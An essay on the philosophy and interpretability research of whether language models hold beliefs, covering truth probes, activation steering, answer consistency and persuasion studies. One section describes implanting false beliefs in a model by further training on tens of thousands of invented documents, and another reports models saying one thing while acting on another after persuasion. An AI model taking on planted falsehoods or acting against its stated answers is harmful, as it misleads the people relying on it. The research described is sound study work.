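The explanation by prediction is not clearly better either. It fits anything a model writes, so if BOT had answered "Uganda", it would have explained that equally well. If we suppose that BOT has the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we should expect it to say that Rwanda is north of Burundi and to give a driver correct directions between the two countries. These expectations could turn out to be wrong, so the supposition is worth testing.

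The debunking argument works for some claims. When a chatbot says it is lonely, we can explain this by the many lonely people whose words are in its training text, and that explanation holds whether or not the chatbot feels anything. Its statements about Burundi can also be explained by its training text, but that text carries information about Burundi, whereas other people's complaints of loneliness carry none about whether the chatbot is lonely.

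Shanahan has a better argument, which the reply about levels doesn't address. He says nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can revise them using evidence from it. A bare language model has nothing to check its words against, so he concludes that its inner workings can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. That conclusion is disputable, because a model might learn a good deal about what is true from text alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take seriously the hypothesis that models keep track of truth and use it to produce their answers.

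Shanahan never ruled out beliefs in systems built on language models. In 2022 he discussed a robot whose language model might suggest fetching a sponge, while a separate module checked whether one was in view. He advised caution about ascribing beliefs even to this robot, partly because it could do so little. Two years later, he wrote that he hadn't meant to support deflationary views of what models can do. He said the word "belief" was originally at home in situations where someone engages with the world, finds something out, and changes what they do and say. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the program is much closer to that than BOT was. Someone could still insist that the *model* inside the agent only predicts words, which raises the separate question of which part of the system would be the believer.

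### Characters and props

Early developers got a base model to hold a conversation by secretly giving it the start of a script. The script described a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI, gave a few sample lines, and ended with the user's question. The model then supplied the AI's next line. In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of all such systems as playing characters. This would let us talk about a chatbot's beliefs and goals, in a phrase Shevlin quotes, "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism", just as we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without anyone thinking we are mistaken about him.

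They were careful not to say what, if anything, lies behind the character. To conclude from the idea of role play that language models have no beliefs or intentions, one must also assume that nobody is playing the role.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words mean nothing and that we treat them as props in a game of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. In the same way, marks on a screen can lead us to imagine that someone has told us something. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, because he thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along and that the subject was private. If she had really thought the program was an intelligent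 being, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

We can learn from such games. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we play the same kind of game when we "ask" a calculator for a sum and trust its "answer".

This is a plausible account of how sensible people could talk to something that had no beliefs or intentions. But it gives us little reason to think that chatbots are like that, because one of Mallory's reasons for calling their words meaningless is that they lack the intentions needed to communicate. Mallory also limits the theory to the chatbots of the time and allows that they may contain representations. A parrot's words may mean nothing, but its brain can still represent things, and it presumably has beliefs if any animal does. So one could accept everything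 Mallory says about a chatbot's words and still think that the chatbot has beliefs.

Anyone who says there is nothing behind the character still has to answer Shevlin's question of why treating it as a believer works so well. He considers whether a chatbot could be like the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense, though no single player is its author. He thinks the comparison fits base models better than it fits assistants.

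Mallory's comparison with calculators suggests another answer. We can rely on a calculator because its outputs match the results of arithmetic, which doesn't require beliefs. A language model's outputs might similarly match the facts about Burundi without the model having beliefs.

That may be enough for BOT, but it is less satisfying for an assistant that takes actions. Suppose the assistant booking the trip to Canberra finds that the morning flight has just sold out, so it books the afternoon one and tells the hotel to expect a late arrival. The model's training data could not have included the sellout, so something in the system must have registered that the flight was full and used this in dealing with the hotel. A fictionalist can refuse to call it a belief, but should then say what is missing. A wide dispositionalist can answer that feelings are missing, but an interpretationist would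 find it much harder to answer.

Mallory suggests that make-believe about chatbots can teach us about their inner workings, much as scientific models teach us about the world. Williams and Bayne also object that if all scientific models are fictions in this sense, calling a chatbot's assertions "fictional" no longer distinguishes them from literal ones.

### Belief and truth

In discussing delusions, Bayne pointed out that a false belief is a mistake, unlike a false daydream. *Are language models rational?* also distinguishes belief from other states this way, calling a false belief defective *as a belief*. Some philosophers conclude that only states subject to a norm of this kind can be beliefs.

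Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues on this basis that the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs or intentions. The argument distinguishes three views of belief. The first is that belief has no norms. The second, which Flowerman calls *mere constitutivism*, is that belief has a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, perhaps as the concept of a goal in football requires the ball to cross the line. The third, *normativism*, is that the norm is stronger, so that a person really *ought* to believe only what is true, for example. Flowerman claims that models have no beliefs if either the second or the third view is correct, and leaves the first aside.

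Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, defends a view of the first kind. We often ought to be careful about what we believe, but he thinks the reason is always more general, such as a moral or personal one. For example, a doctor ought to get the dose right because a mistake could hurt the patient. If Papineau is right, the argument rests on a false premise.

Even on the other two views, one has to show that models can't be subject to the norm. The obvious argument is that their training applies a different standard. A base model that continues a flat-earther's speech with the word "flat" has made a good prediction, even though the sentence is false. An assistant's raters may reward answers they like to hear, as in the case of Boris Frump.

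It won't help to reply that an assistant usually gets things right. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom's warning that talk of dispositions may blur the line between "what is done and what is correct". A child who always writes that 7 + 5 = 13 has a perfectly steady disposition and is wrong every time. So we can't show that a system is answerable to the truth just by describing what it regularly does. (The paper itself suggests that we might still be able to explain norms in naturalistic terms.)

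Much depends on where the norm is supposed to come from. Schnurr (2017), a doctoral thesis on whether belief is essentially normative, discusses four versions of the idea. One, *intentional teleologism*, is roughly the view that believers aim at the truth. On another, *teleo-functionalism*, beliefs have the function of being true, somewhat as hearts have the function of pumping blood. A heart needn't understand its function, and it keeps that function even when it fails to pump.

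A model might qualify on the teleo-functional version. If training can give an assistant's sentences the function of informing people, as Williams and Bayne suggest, it can presumably do the same for the states that produce those sentences. The raters' poor judgment needn't prevent this, since our own beliefs are supposed to be true even though natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having children rather than for being right.

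### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say in *AI assertion* that a speaker can assert something only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe things, and only if the people it talks to can sanction it. They think base models don't meet the first requirement, but some assistants may.

Williams and Bayne explain the second requirement as three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A chatbot might meet the first two, because people notice which chatbots are reliable and developers use people's ratings to change how chatbots answer. To explain the third, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Nothing is at stake for the thermometer, so it seems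 wrong to say that we have punished it or that it was asserting anything. Butlin and Viebahn think something would probably have to be conscious, or care about itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

Williams and Bayne reply that a toddler doesn't suffer much from losing credibility either, and they take chatbots' mixed results as a sign of proto-assertion. This doesn't commit them to saying the same of the thermometer, which can't defend its readings, explain them, or switch from reporting to storytelling. They think that if it had all these abilities, it would seem less obvious that it wasn't a proto-asserter.

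According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, a speaker needs more than interests to assert something. In the kind of conversation it takes as its model, each speaker considers what the other wants to know and tries to get things right for them, which is a kind of respect. If you show me this respect and I don't return it, I am taking advantage of you. The paper argues that we owe chatbots no such respect, so they can't be showing it to us and therefore can't assert anything. But someone who thinks that chatbots have beliefs and desires may not agree that we owe them no such respect.

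Both arguments are about assertion, and extending them to belief would take a further argument. Asserting something may require being able to believe it, but it doesn't follow that believing something requires being able to assert it. Fido asserts nothing but may still have beliefs, and a person incapable of respecting anybody could still believe that it was raining.

### Who else would have no beliefs?

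Some of these arguments would also rule out beliefs or intentions in animals, toddlers or people with delusions. Anyone who thinks that a dog believes something about a bone can't use an argument that would rule out that belief too.

| What the argument requires | Who else might fail |
|---|---|
| For belief: that we can't explain the behaviour without mentioning beliefs | Everyone, if nerve cells explain what people do |
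| For belief: an ability to learn from the world and change course | Perhaps people with delusions, but only about the delusion |
| For belief: an understanding that beliefs ought to be true | Dogs, and probably toddlers |
| For belief: states with the function of being true | None of them |
| For assertion: that losing credibility is bad for the speaker | Toddlers |

If every belief had to respond to evidence, the woman who said she was dead wouldn't have believed it. Shanahan requires only a general ability to learn from the world, which she presumably had, since she could have learned everyday facts such as what was for lunch. On the teleo-functional version of the norm, her delusion could be a belief that failed to perform its function.

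We could weaken Butlin and Viebahn's third condition to require only that something can be bad for the speaker. Toddlers would then pass, because they can be hungry or hurt, and the thermometer would still fail. But the weaker condition would still be a condition on assertion.

People who grant beliefs to dogs and toddlers can still argue that a language model has none because it can't learn from the world, or because none of its states has the function of being true. Both arguments are strongest against a base model that only continues text. They are weaker against an agent that checks its own work and was trained to get things right, so someone could consistently deny that the base model has beliefs but hesitate about the agent.

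## Whether models contain states that work as beliefs

Researchers can record every number a language model computes and change any of them while the model is running, which nobody can do with a person or a dog. They can therefore look inside a model for a state that works partly as a belief does. Such a state would have to differ between sentences the model treats as true and sentences it treats as false, and the model would have to use that difference when producing text.

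### How a probe works

A language model processes text in stages called *layers*, each of which updates a list of numbers, or *vector*, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A *probe* is a much simpler program that receives one of these vectors, without the text, and estimates how likely it is that the sentence the model read is true. Researchers usually give it the last token's vector, because each vector can carry information only from its own token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole sentence.

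The most common kind is a *linear* probe, for which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give this formula:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector for the sentence, μ is the average vector for the training sentences, and w is a list of numbers the probe has learned. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the matching number in w and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the sum into a probability, p.

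Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with μ = (1, 0, 2) and w = (0.8, −0.2, 0.4). If "Paris is in France" produces h = (3, 1, 1), then h − μ = (2, 1, −1). The score is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73. If "Paris is in Japan" produces h = (0, 1, 3), the score is −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.6 and the probability is about 0.35, so the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

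The probe learns w from sentences that people have labelled true or false. Training adjusts w until the true sentences get probabilities near 1 and the false ones near 0. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If we picture each vector as a point in space, w is an arrow, and sentences further along it get higher scores. Researchers call this arrow a *truth direction*.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes detect a difference between true and false sentences that the model has learned or create that difference themselves. They trained probes on statements about animals, first with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and then with random numbers in place of its weights. They measured how often a probe ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 1.0 on the ordinary model and between 0.50 and 0.58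 on the random one, so the ordinary model had learned the difference.

The 0.73 in the example still isn't the model's credence that Paris is in France. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. A probe could likewise extract information from a model that the model never uses.

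### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could use the activations of OPT-6.7B, an earlier Meta model, to tell true statements from false ones. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and an extra set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time.

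They then added the word "not", as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 82 per cent of scientific facts correctly did so for only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. These probes behaved as if they responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belonged together, regardless of the "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original facts and on negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

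In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without using labels. They gave a probe pairs of sentences such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe assigned them probabilities p and q, it received a penalty of

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

Training favours a probe whose two outputs are consistent with each other and close to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25. The method was often right more than 80 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent on GPT-J, the one model in the study built like today's chatbots.

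The penalty does not favour the true sentence over the false one. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probes got very low penalties but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At one layer, a probe gave sentences without a "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which also divides the pairs consistently.

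Bao and colleagues think the fault lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on statements without negation and tested them on negated statements about the same six subjects. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and five in Llama-3.1-70B, and worked on all six in the assistant version of the 70B model. They counted any score above 0.5 as working, a low bar, but the trend is clear. A researcher behind an influential 2023 study reports a similar trend in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, after testing versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

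Results also depend on the layer probed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it labelled nearly every negated sentence backwards, but from the middle layers onwards it labelled them well. This suggests that the model takes several layers to combine the claim with the "not". It doesn't explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, though, because they used some of their model's last layers.

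### Making a model treat a false sentence as true

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a truth direction by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They then asked the model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along this direction while it processed the statement, and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Shifting the activations could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

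This is much better evidence of something like belief than a probe alone. But the model's only task was to say "true" or "false", so the direction might have represented something shallow, such as the model being about to write "true".

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models retract an answer they have just given, a response closer to what we expect of a believer. Models mostly failed to retract wrong answers when the usual internal signs indicated that they "believed" them. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards disbelief, it was more likely to try to check its answer and to retract it. A person who doubts what she has just said also tends to check it, so the internal state seems to have more than one of a belief's typical effects.

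It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief than to test whether it uses one for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". But what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals. An honest speaker and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth, yet they say opposite things.

### Four conditions

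Herrmann and Levinstein later drew on these successes and failures to propose four conditions for a belief-like state.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Read it for settled facts, such as where cities are |
| Coherence | The state fits together across rewordings and logically related sentences | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
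| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | Train a probe on cities and try it on plants or numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as a believer would, in working out what to write | Change the state and see whether the model does worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. A model trained on lies might reasonably believe them, so one could require only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but this is much harder to test. Azaria and Mitchell's probes showed that accuracy alone isn't enough, and the probes that detected "not" showed the same for coherence.

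All four conditions come in degrees. A state might be right about 95 per cent of settled facts or 70 per cent. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent. A model might have one truth direction for all subjects or a different one for every narrow subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be somewhere in between. They say the more fully a state meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of the state as belief-like. A state can also meet one condition well and another badly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the conditions to states that seem to represent emotions in models, and finds good evidence of use, too little evidence of uniformity, and no direct equivalent of accuracy.

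Even if we knew everything about a model's activations, we could still find that one of its states is very accurate, fairly coherent, and used for some tasks but not others. Further measurements would add detail to this description without telling us how much of each condition is enough for belief. This matters for the dispute about stored representations, in which looking inside was supposed to settle cases that behaviour didn't, on the grounds that Ben has either stored the fact about the bridge or hasn't.

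The model's general way of representing truth is a matter of degree here, which is different from having a credence or being in between about one particular claim.

Whether a model meets the uniformity condition also depends partly on what we know. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition because a state would be little use to us if we had to look for it in a new place for every sentence. If researchers found a rule for where to look, the same model could then meet the condition without having changed. The condition is a sensible test of whether talk of belief is useful, but an odd way to find out whether the model has beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think people store beliefs in separate fragments, have little reason to accept the condition. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

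### Applying the conditions in 2026

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main vector that each layer updates and on single *attention heads* (the "heads" of the title), the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did next. Probes trained on varied data had truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it partly by testing probes on datasets the probes weren't trained on, and partly with probes whose probabilities matched how often sentences were true. The results were most encouraging for single attention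 heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires a state to play only a basic version of belief's role. Models' moderate coherence would worry Donald Davidson more, because he thought opinions had to largely fit together to count as beliefs.

The result on uniformity doesn't settle whether a probe trained on many subjects finds one direction that the model uses for all of them or a compromise between several separate directions. Either would let us tell which statements about new subjects the model treats as true, but only the first would be a single representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark had already found that the best direction for positive statements about cities differed from the best one for negative statements.

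Poulis and colleagues found other limits in four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Truth directions for simple facts appeared in early or middle layers. They appeared in much later layers for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements about how many cities on a list are in Germany, and the probes carried over less well as the number of steps increased. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction. Some of this may not count against belief, since most people have no opinion about whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13 until they work it out, and a model may also have none until it finishes the calculation.

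In much larger models that reason in writing before answering, researchers may have to look at more than one token. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's answers to exam questions using their activations partway through the reasoning. Linear probes that used one token at a time did little better than guessing. Probes that combined many tokens, with learned weights, succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three-quarters of GPT-OSS's.

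These probes predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. What they detect is therefore closer to a belief than a truth label is, since beliefs can be false. But a state that predicts the model will write "B" might be a judgment that B is correct or a plan to write "B", and we can't tell which from the probe's success.

### Chalmers's thought log

Telling a judgment from a plan is part of what Chalmers calls *propositional interpretability*, the project of identifying an AI system's whole attitudes from its internal states. He proposes that researchers try to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

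Current methods can do parts of this. In one experiment, researchers garbled the words "The Eiffel Tower" inside GPT-J, so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They could make a model say "Rome" instead by altering the weights in the layer they had found, and it would then advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". This looks more like a new tendency to follow one phrase with another than a new belief about where the tower is, though the edit affected more than the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in".

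Other researchers have found millions of units that respond to particular concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased that unit's activity, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify a thought. As Chalmers says, a system in which "kill" and "humans" were both active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Feng and colleagues have a method that also identifies which concepts the model has joined together. It can show, for example, that the model represents Greg, rather than someone else in a story, as living in Italy.

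The attitude is harder to read. Researchers can train a probe for belief-like states because they know which sentences are true, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. A thought log would also have to include unexpected thoughts, and most probes detect only what researchers trained them to detect. Chalmers adds that we can't simply rely on a model's written reasoning, because it often leaves out or misdescribes what produced the answer.

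### Truth, or what people call true

Researchers can label sentences as true or false only when their truth is settled. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the true sentences in such a set also tend to share many other properties, such as being easy to confirm online, widely believed, and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would look as successful as one that detected truth.

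We can rule out some of the properties other than truth that a probe might track. Many people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a probe that tracked popular opinion should give that claim a high score. Separating truth from what experts accept is much harder, because we would need sentences on which the experts are wrong and we know better.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how a truth direction could arise from predicting words. In much of what people write, true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it works out which kind of text it is reading. The researchers built a very small model that first memorised individual facts, then slowly learned to separate true statements from false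 ones, and its predictions improved. This is a good answer to Shanahan's claim that the inner workings of a word predictor can't be sensitive to truth. But to predict text, the model needs to know only what a reliable writer would say, so the experiment fits equally well with the view that the direction represents that rather than truth.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) alternatively proposes that a model's internal states show whether it is recalling something it has learned. The researchers could detect false answers that had little to do with what the model had learned about the subject, but had much more trouble detecting errors that came from the same process as correct answers. For example, a model that strongly associates a politician with Chicago might wrongly say that he was born there.

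This is a failure in a lie detector, though less clearly one in a test for beliefs, because a sincere mistake should look like a correct belief inside the model. But recalling something isn't the same as believing it, since most of us can recall that Zeus lived on Mount Olympus without thinking it's true. To tell recall from belief, we would have to test whether the model also relies on what it recalls, as the experiments on retracting answers began to do.

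These readings matter more on some theories of belief than on others. Representationalists care about a state's content, so they may say that a model that tracks what experts accept believes only that experts accept a claim, not the claim itself. That would support those who deny that models have beliefs about the world, but they would have to grant that models have beliefs about what people say. The distinction matters less to narrow dispositionalists, because a model that asserts what experts accept, reasons from it and acts on it has most of the dispositions of someone who believes it. Schwitzgebel would still want to know whether the model feels anything, which none of these probes measures.

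Interpretationists don't require an inner representation of truth to attribute beliefs, but researchers could use an agent's behaviour to test what a truth direction represents. After an agent finds that a file is missing, they could shift its activations along that direction so that it represents the file as present. If only its answer to "Is the file there?" changed, the direction might represent little more than how the agent talks. If the agent also stopped trying to create the file, tried to open it, and looked for another explanation when that failed, the state would play much of the role of a belief.

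## Whether a model's apparent beliefs hold steady, and whose they are

Suppose an assistant answers "Canberra" when you ask it to name the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when you ask which city is Australia's capital. A dispositionalist would hesitate to say that it believes either answer, because a belief is a pattern across many situations, and here the answer changes when only the wording does. A representationalist could say that the model has stored the right answer and sometimes fails to retrieve it, as Ben failed to think of the closed bridge.

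A change of answer doesn't always count against belief. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia could still say "Sydney" while playing a bad geography student, and she should reconsider her belief if she sees good evidence against it. Rewording a question is a clearer test because it gives the model no reason to change its answer.

### Asking the same question in other words

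In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning and turned off the randomness in how the models pick words, so any difference in the answers had to come from the wording.

The table shows how the scoring works, using invented results for a model that answers five questions, each in its original wording and in four other wordings.

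| Capital of | Original wording | Four rewordings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 1.0 |
| Canada | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 1.0 |
| Turkey | ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | 0.4 |
| Brazil | ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 0.6 |
| Kazakhstan | ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 0.0 |

In the original wording, the model gets three out of five right, or 60 per cent. Its average over all the wordings is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 5, which is also 60 per cent. But its usual result differs from its original result for two of the five countries, Turkey and Brazil, so its *mismatch rate* is 40 per cent. The two averages are the same because the model's lower score on Turkey and higher score on Brazil cancel out. It is right in every wording for only two countries, and in at least one wording for four.

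Something similar happened with real models. On a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent right with the original wording and 38.4 per cent when scored by its most common result for each question. Yet its mismatch rate was 14 per cent, and its results varied on 30 per cent of the questions. On a set of mathematics problems, its results varied on only 8 per cent. A much smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B, had a mismatch rate of 23 per cent on another test, though its overall accuracy did not change.

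These scores measure something slightly different from steadiness of belief, because the researchers sorted factual answers into right, wrong and not attempted. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" would count as the same result, while "Canberra" and "I don't know" would count as different, although someone who sometimes can't recall a name isn't contradicting himself. A model that always said "Sydney" would be perfectly consistent, and we would have as much reason to say it had a belief as if it always said "Canberra". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) avoids part of this problem by counting the distinct answers models gave. When the questions were reworded, models on average gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 per cent of them.

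Larger Qwen 3 models were steadier than smaller ones, and reasoning in writing before answering also helped. Models from late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so they are probably steadier too, though we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Faghih and colleagues think that models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it, since they often answer correctly under at least one wording of a question. This would make them like the man with the fading name, who needs the right hint, though lucky guesses could produce the same result. When the researchers had models reword a question before answering it, six out of seven gave more right answers. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent right with hardly any more wrong answers, which fits the retrieval explanation. Qwen 3 8B went from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent right, but its wrong answers rose from 48 to 76 per cent, so it seems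 mainly to have guessed more often.

### Arguments and long conversations

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to take sides on a question before and after another activity. For questions about moral dilemmas and whether to grant risky requests, the model either debated the question with another model or the other model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it. For questions about policies such as gun control, the model read long political texts or did its own research. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The persuasion column covers only attempts that relied on information.

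| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

A believer should sometimes change their mind after hearing an argument, so it matters whether the models were responding to good reasons or just to pressure. The persuaders also appealed to values, social norms, empathy and the opinions of prominent people, and their choice made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5 changed between 61 and 73 per cent of its answers depending on the appeal, and GPT-OSS-120B between 23 and 24 per cent. If the models had been weighing evidence, we might expect information to have worked much better than the opinions of prominent people. This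 isn't conclusive, because information may not settle a moral dilemma.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side, as choosing a vegan restaurant might. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40 per cent of these choices but 25 per cent of its stated answers. With persuasion, the stated answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early in the conversation, while their behaviour kept changing. A model partway through such a conversation may therefore say one thing and act on another. Schwitzgebel could describe it much as he describes Daniel, the graduate student who talks about equal respect but condescends to waiters.

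### Training a model to believe something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to get Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false claims that they had chosen, and measured how deeply it believed them. Some were plausible news, but one was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, and another was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F.

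They compared three methods: stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing the weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. They then looked for three signs of what they call *belief depth*.

A deeply held belief should carry over to related tasks, so the researchers gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The belief should also survive a challenge, so they warned the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to test whether the claim resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal representations, as a deeply held belief should.

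Editing the weights worked poorly. A model that had the claim in its instructions used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged, rather like the lawyer who accepts her client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. Training on documents had the deepest effect. The trained models kept most of the claims when challenged and often argued back. Thinking for longer made little difference. A Qwen model trained this way recalled that the usual advice was 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

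The model that had learned the false law of gravity was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Ellen's grasp of her rule about Spanish nouns was similarly uneven.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the claims as true, whether the model got them from its instructions or from the documents. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. These still picked out most of the falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. But the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have been detecting traces of that wording rather than disbelief.

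Slocum and colleagues therefore have a graded measure, but it doesn't give each belief a single grade. The claims in the model's instructions did well on related tasks and ordinary probes but badly under challenge, and nobody has said how much each result should count. Depth also differs from credence, since you can be only fairly confident that a restaurant is open and still be hard to talk out of that opinion.

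The measure also leaves out some of the most relevant evidence, because the researchers discarded replies that didn't clearly favour either the true claim or the false one. That makes sense for finding out which claim the model favoured, but the discarded replies are the ones that could show whether it was in between.

The test also treats resistance to argument as evidence of belief. The model that argued against the implanted claims was right, and a person who held on to a falsehood through four rounds of good objections might remind us of someone with a delusion. Grace Helton thinks believers must be able to change their minds when they get strong evidence, so she would want to know what would change the model's answer. Geng and colleagues worry about models that change their answers too easily, while Slocum and colleagues treat resistance as a sign that a belief is deep. To tell which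 models respond to reasons, researchers would have to compare the effects of good and bad arguments on the same question.

Slocum's team studied isolated facts, and they note that values and larger systems of belief may behave differently. Their measure also leaves out feelings, which Schwitzgebel would count as part of belief.

### Who would have the belief?

If one person says Australia's capital is Canberra and another says it is Sydney, neither has been inconsistent. Before we treat a model's varying answers as inconsistent, we need to know whether they come from the same believer.

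Chalmers discusses several candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise his reasons for rejecting the most obvious ones in *Where is the Mind?*. He rejects the trained network because it behaves too differently in different conversations and doesn't change during them. He rejects the hardware because one chip can process many conversations at once, and one conversation can move from a computer in New York to another in Texas. A third candidate is a *virtual instance*, the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some chatbots switch to a different network partway through a conversation, so Chalmers favours the *thread*, a series of such instances, each of which picks up the conversation where the previous one left off.

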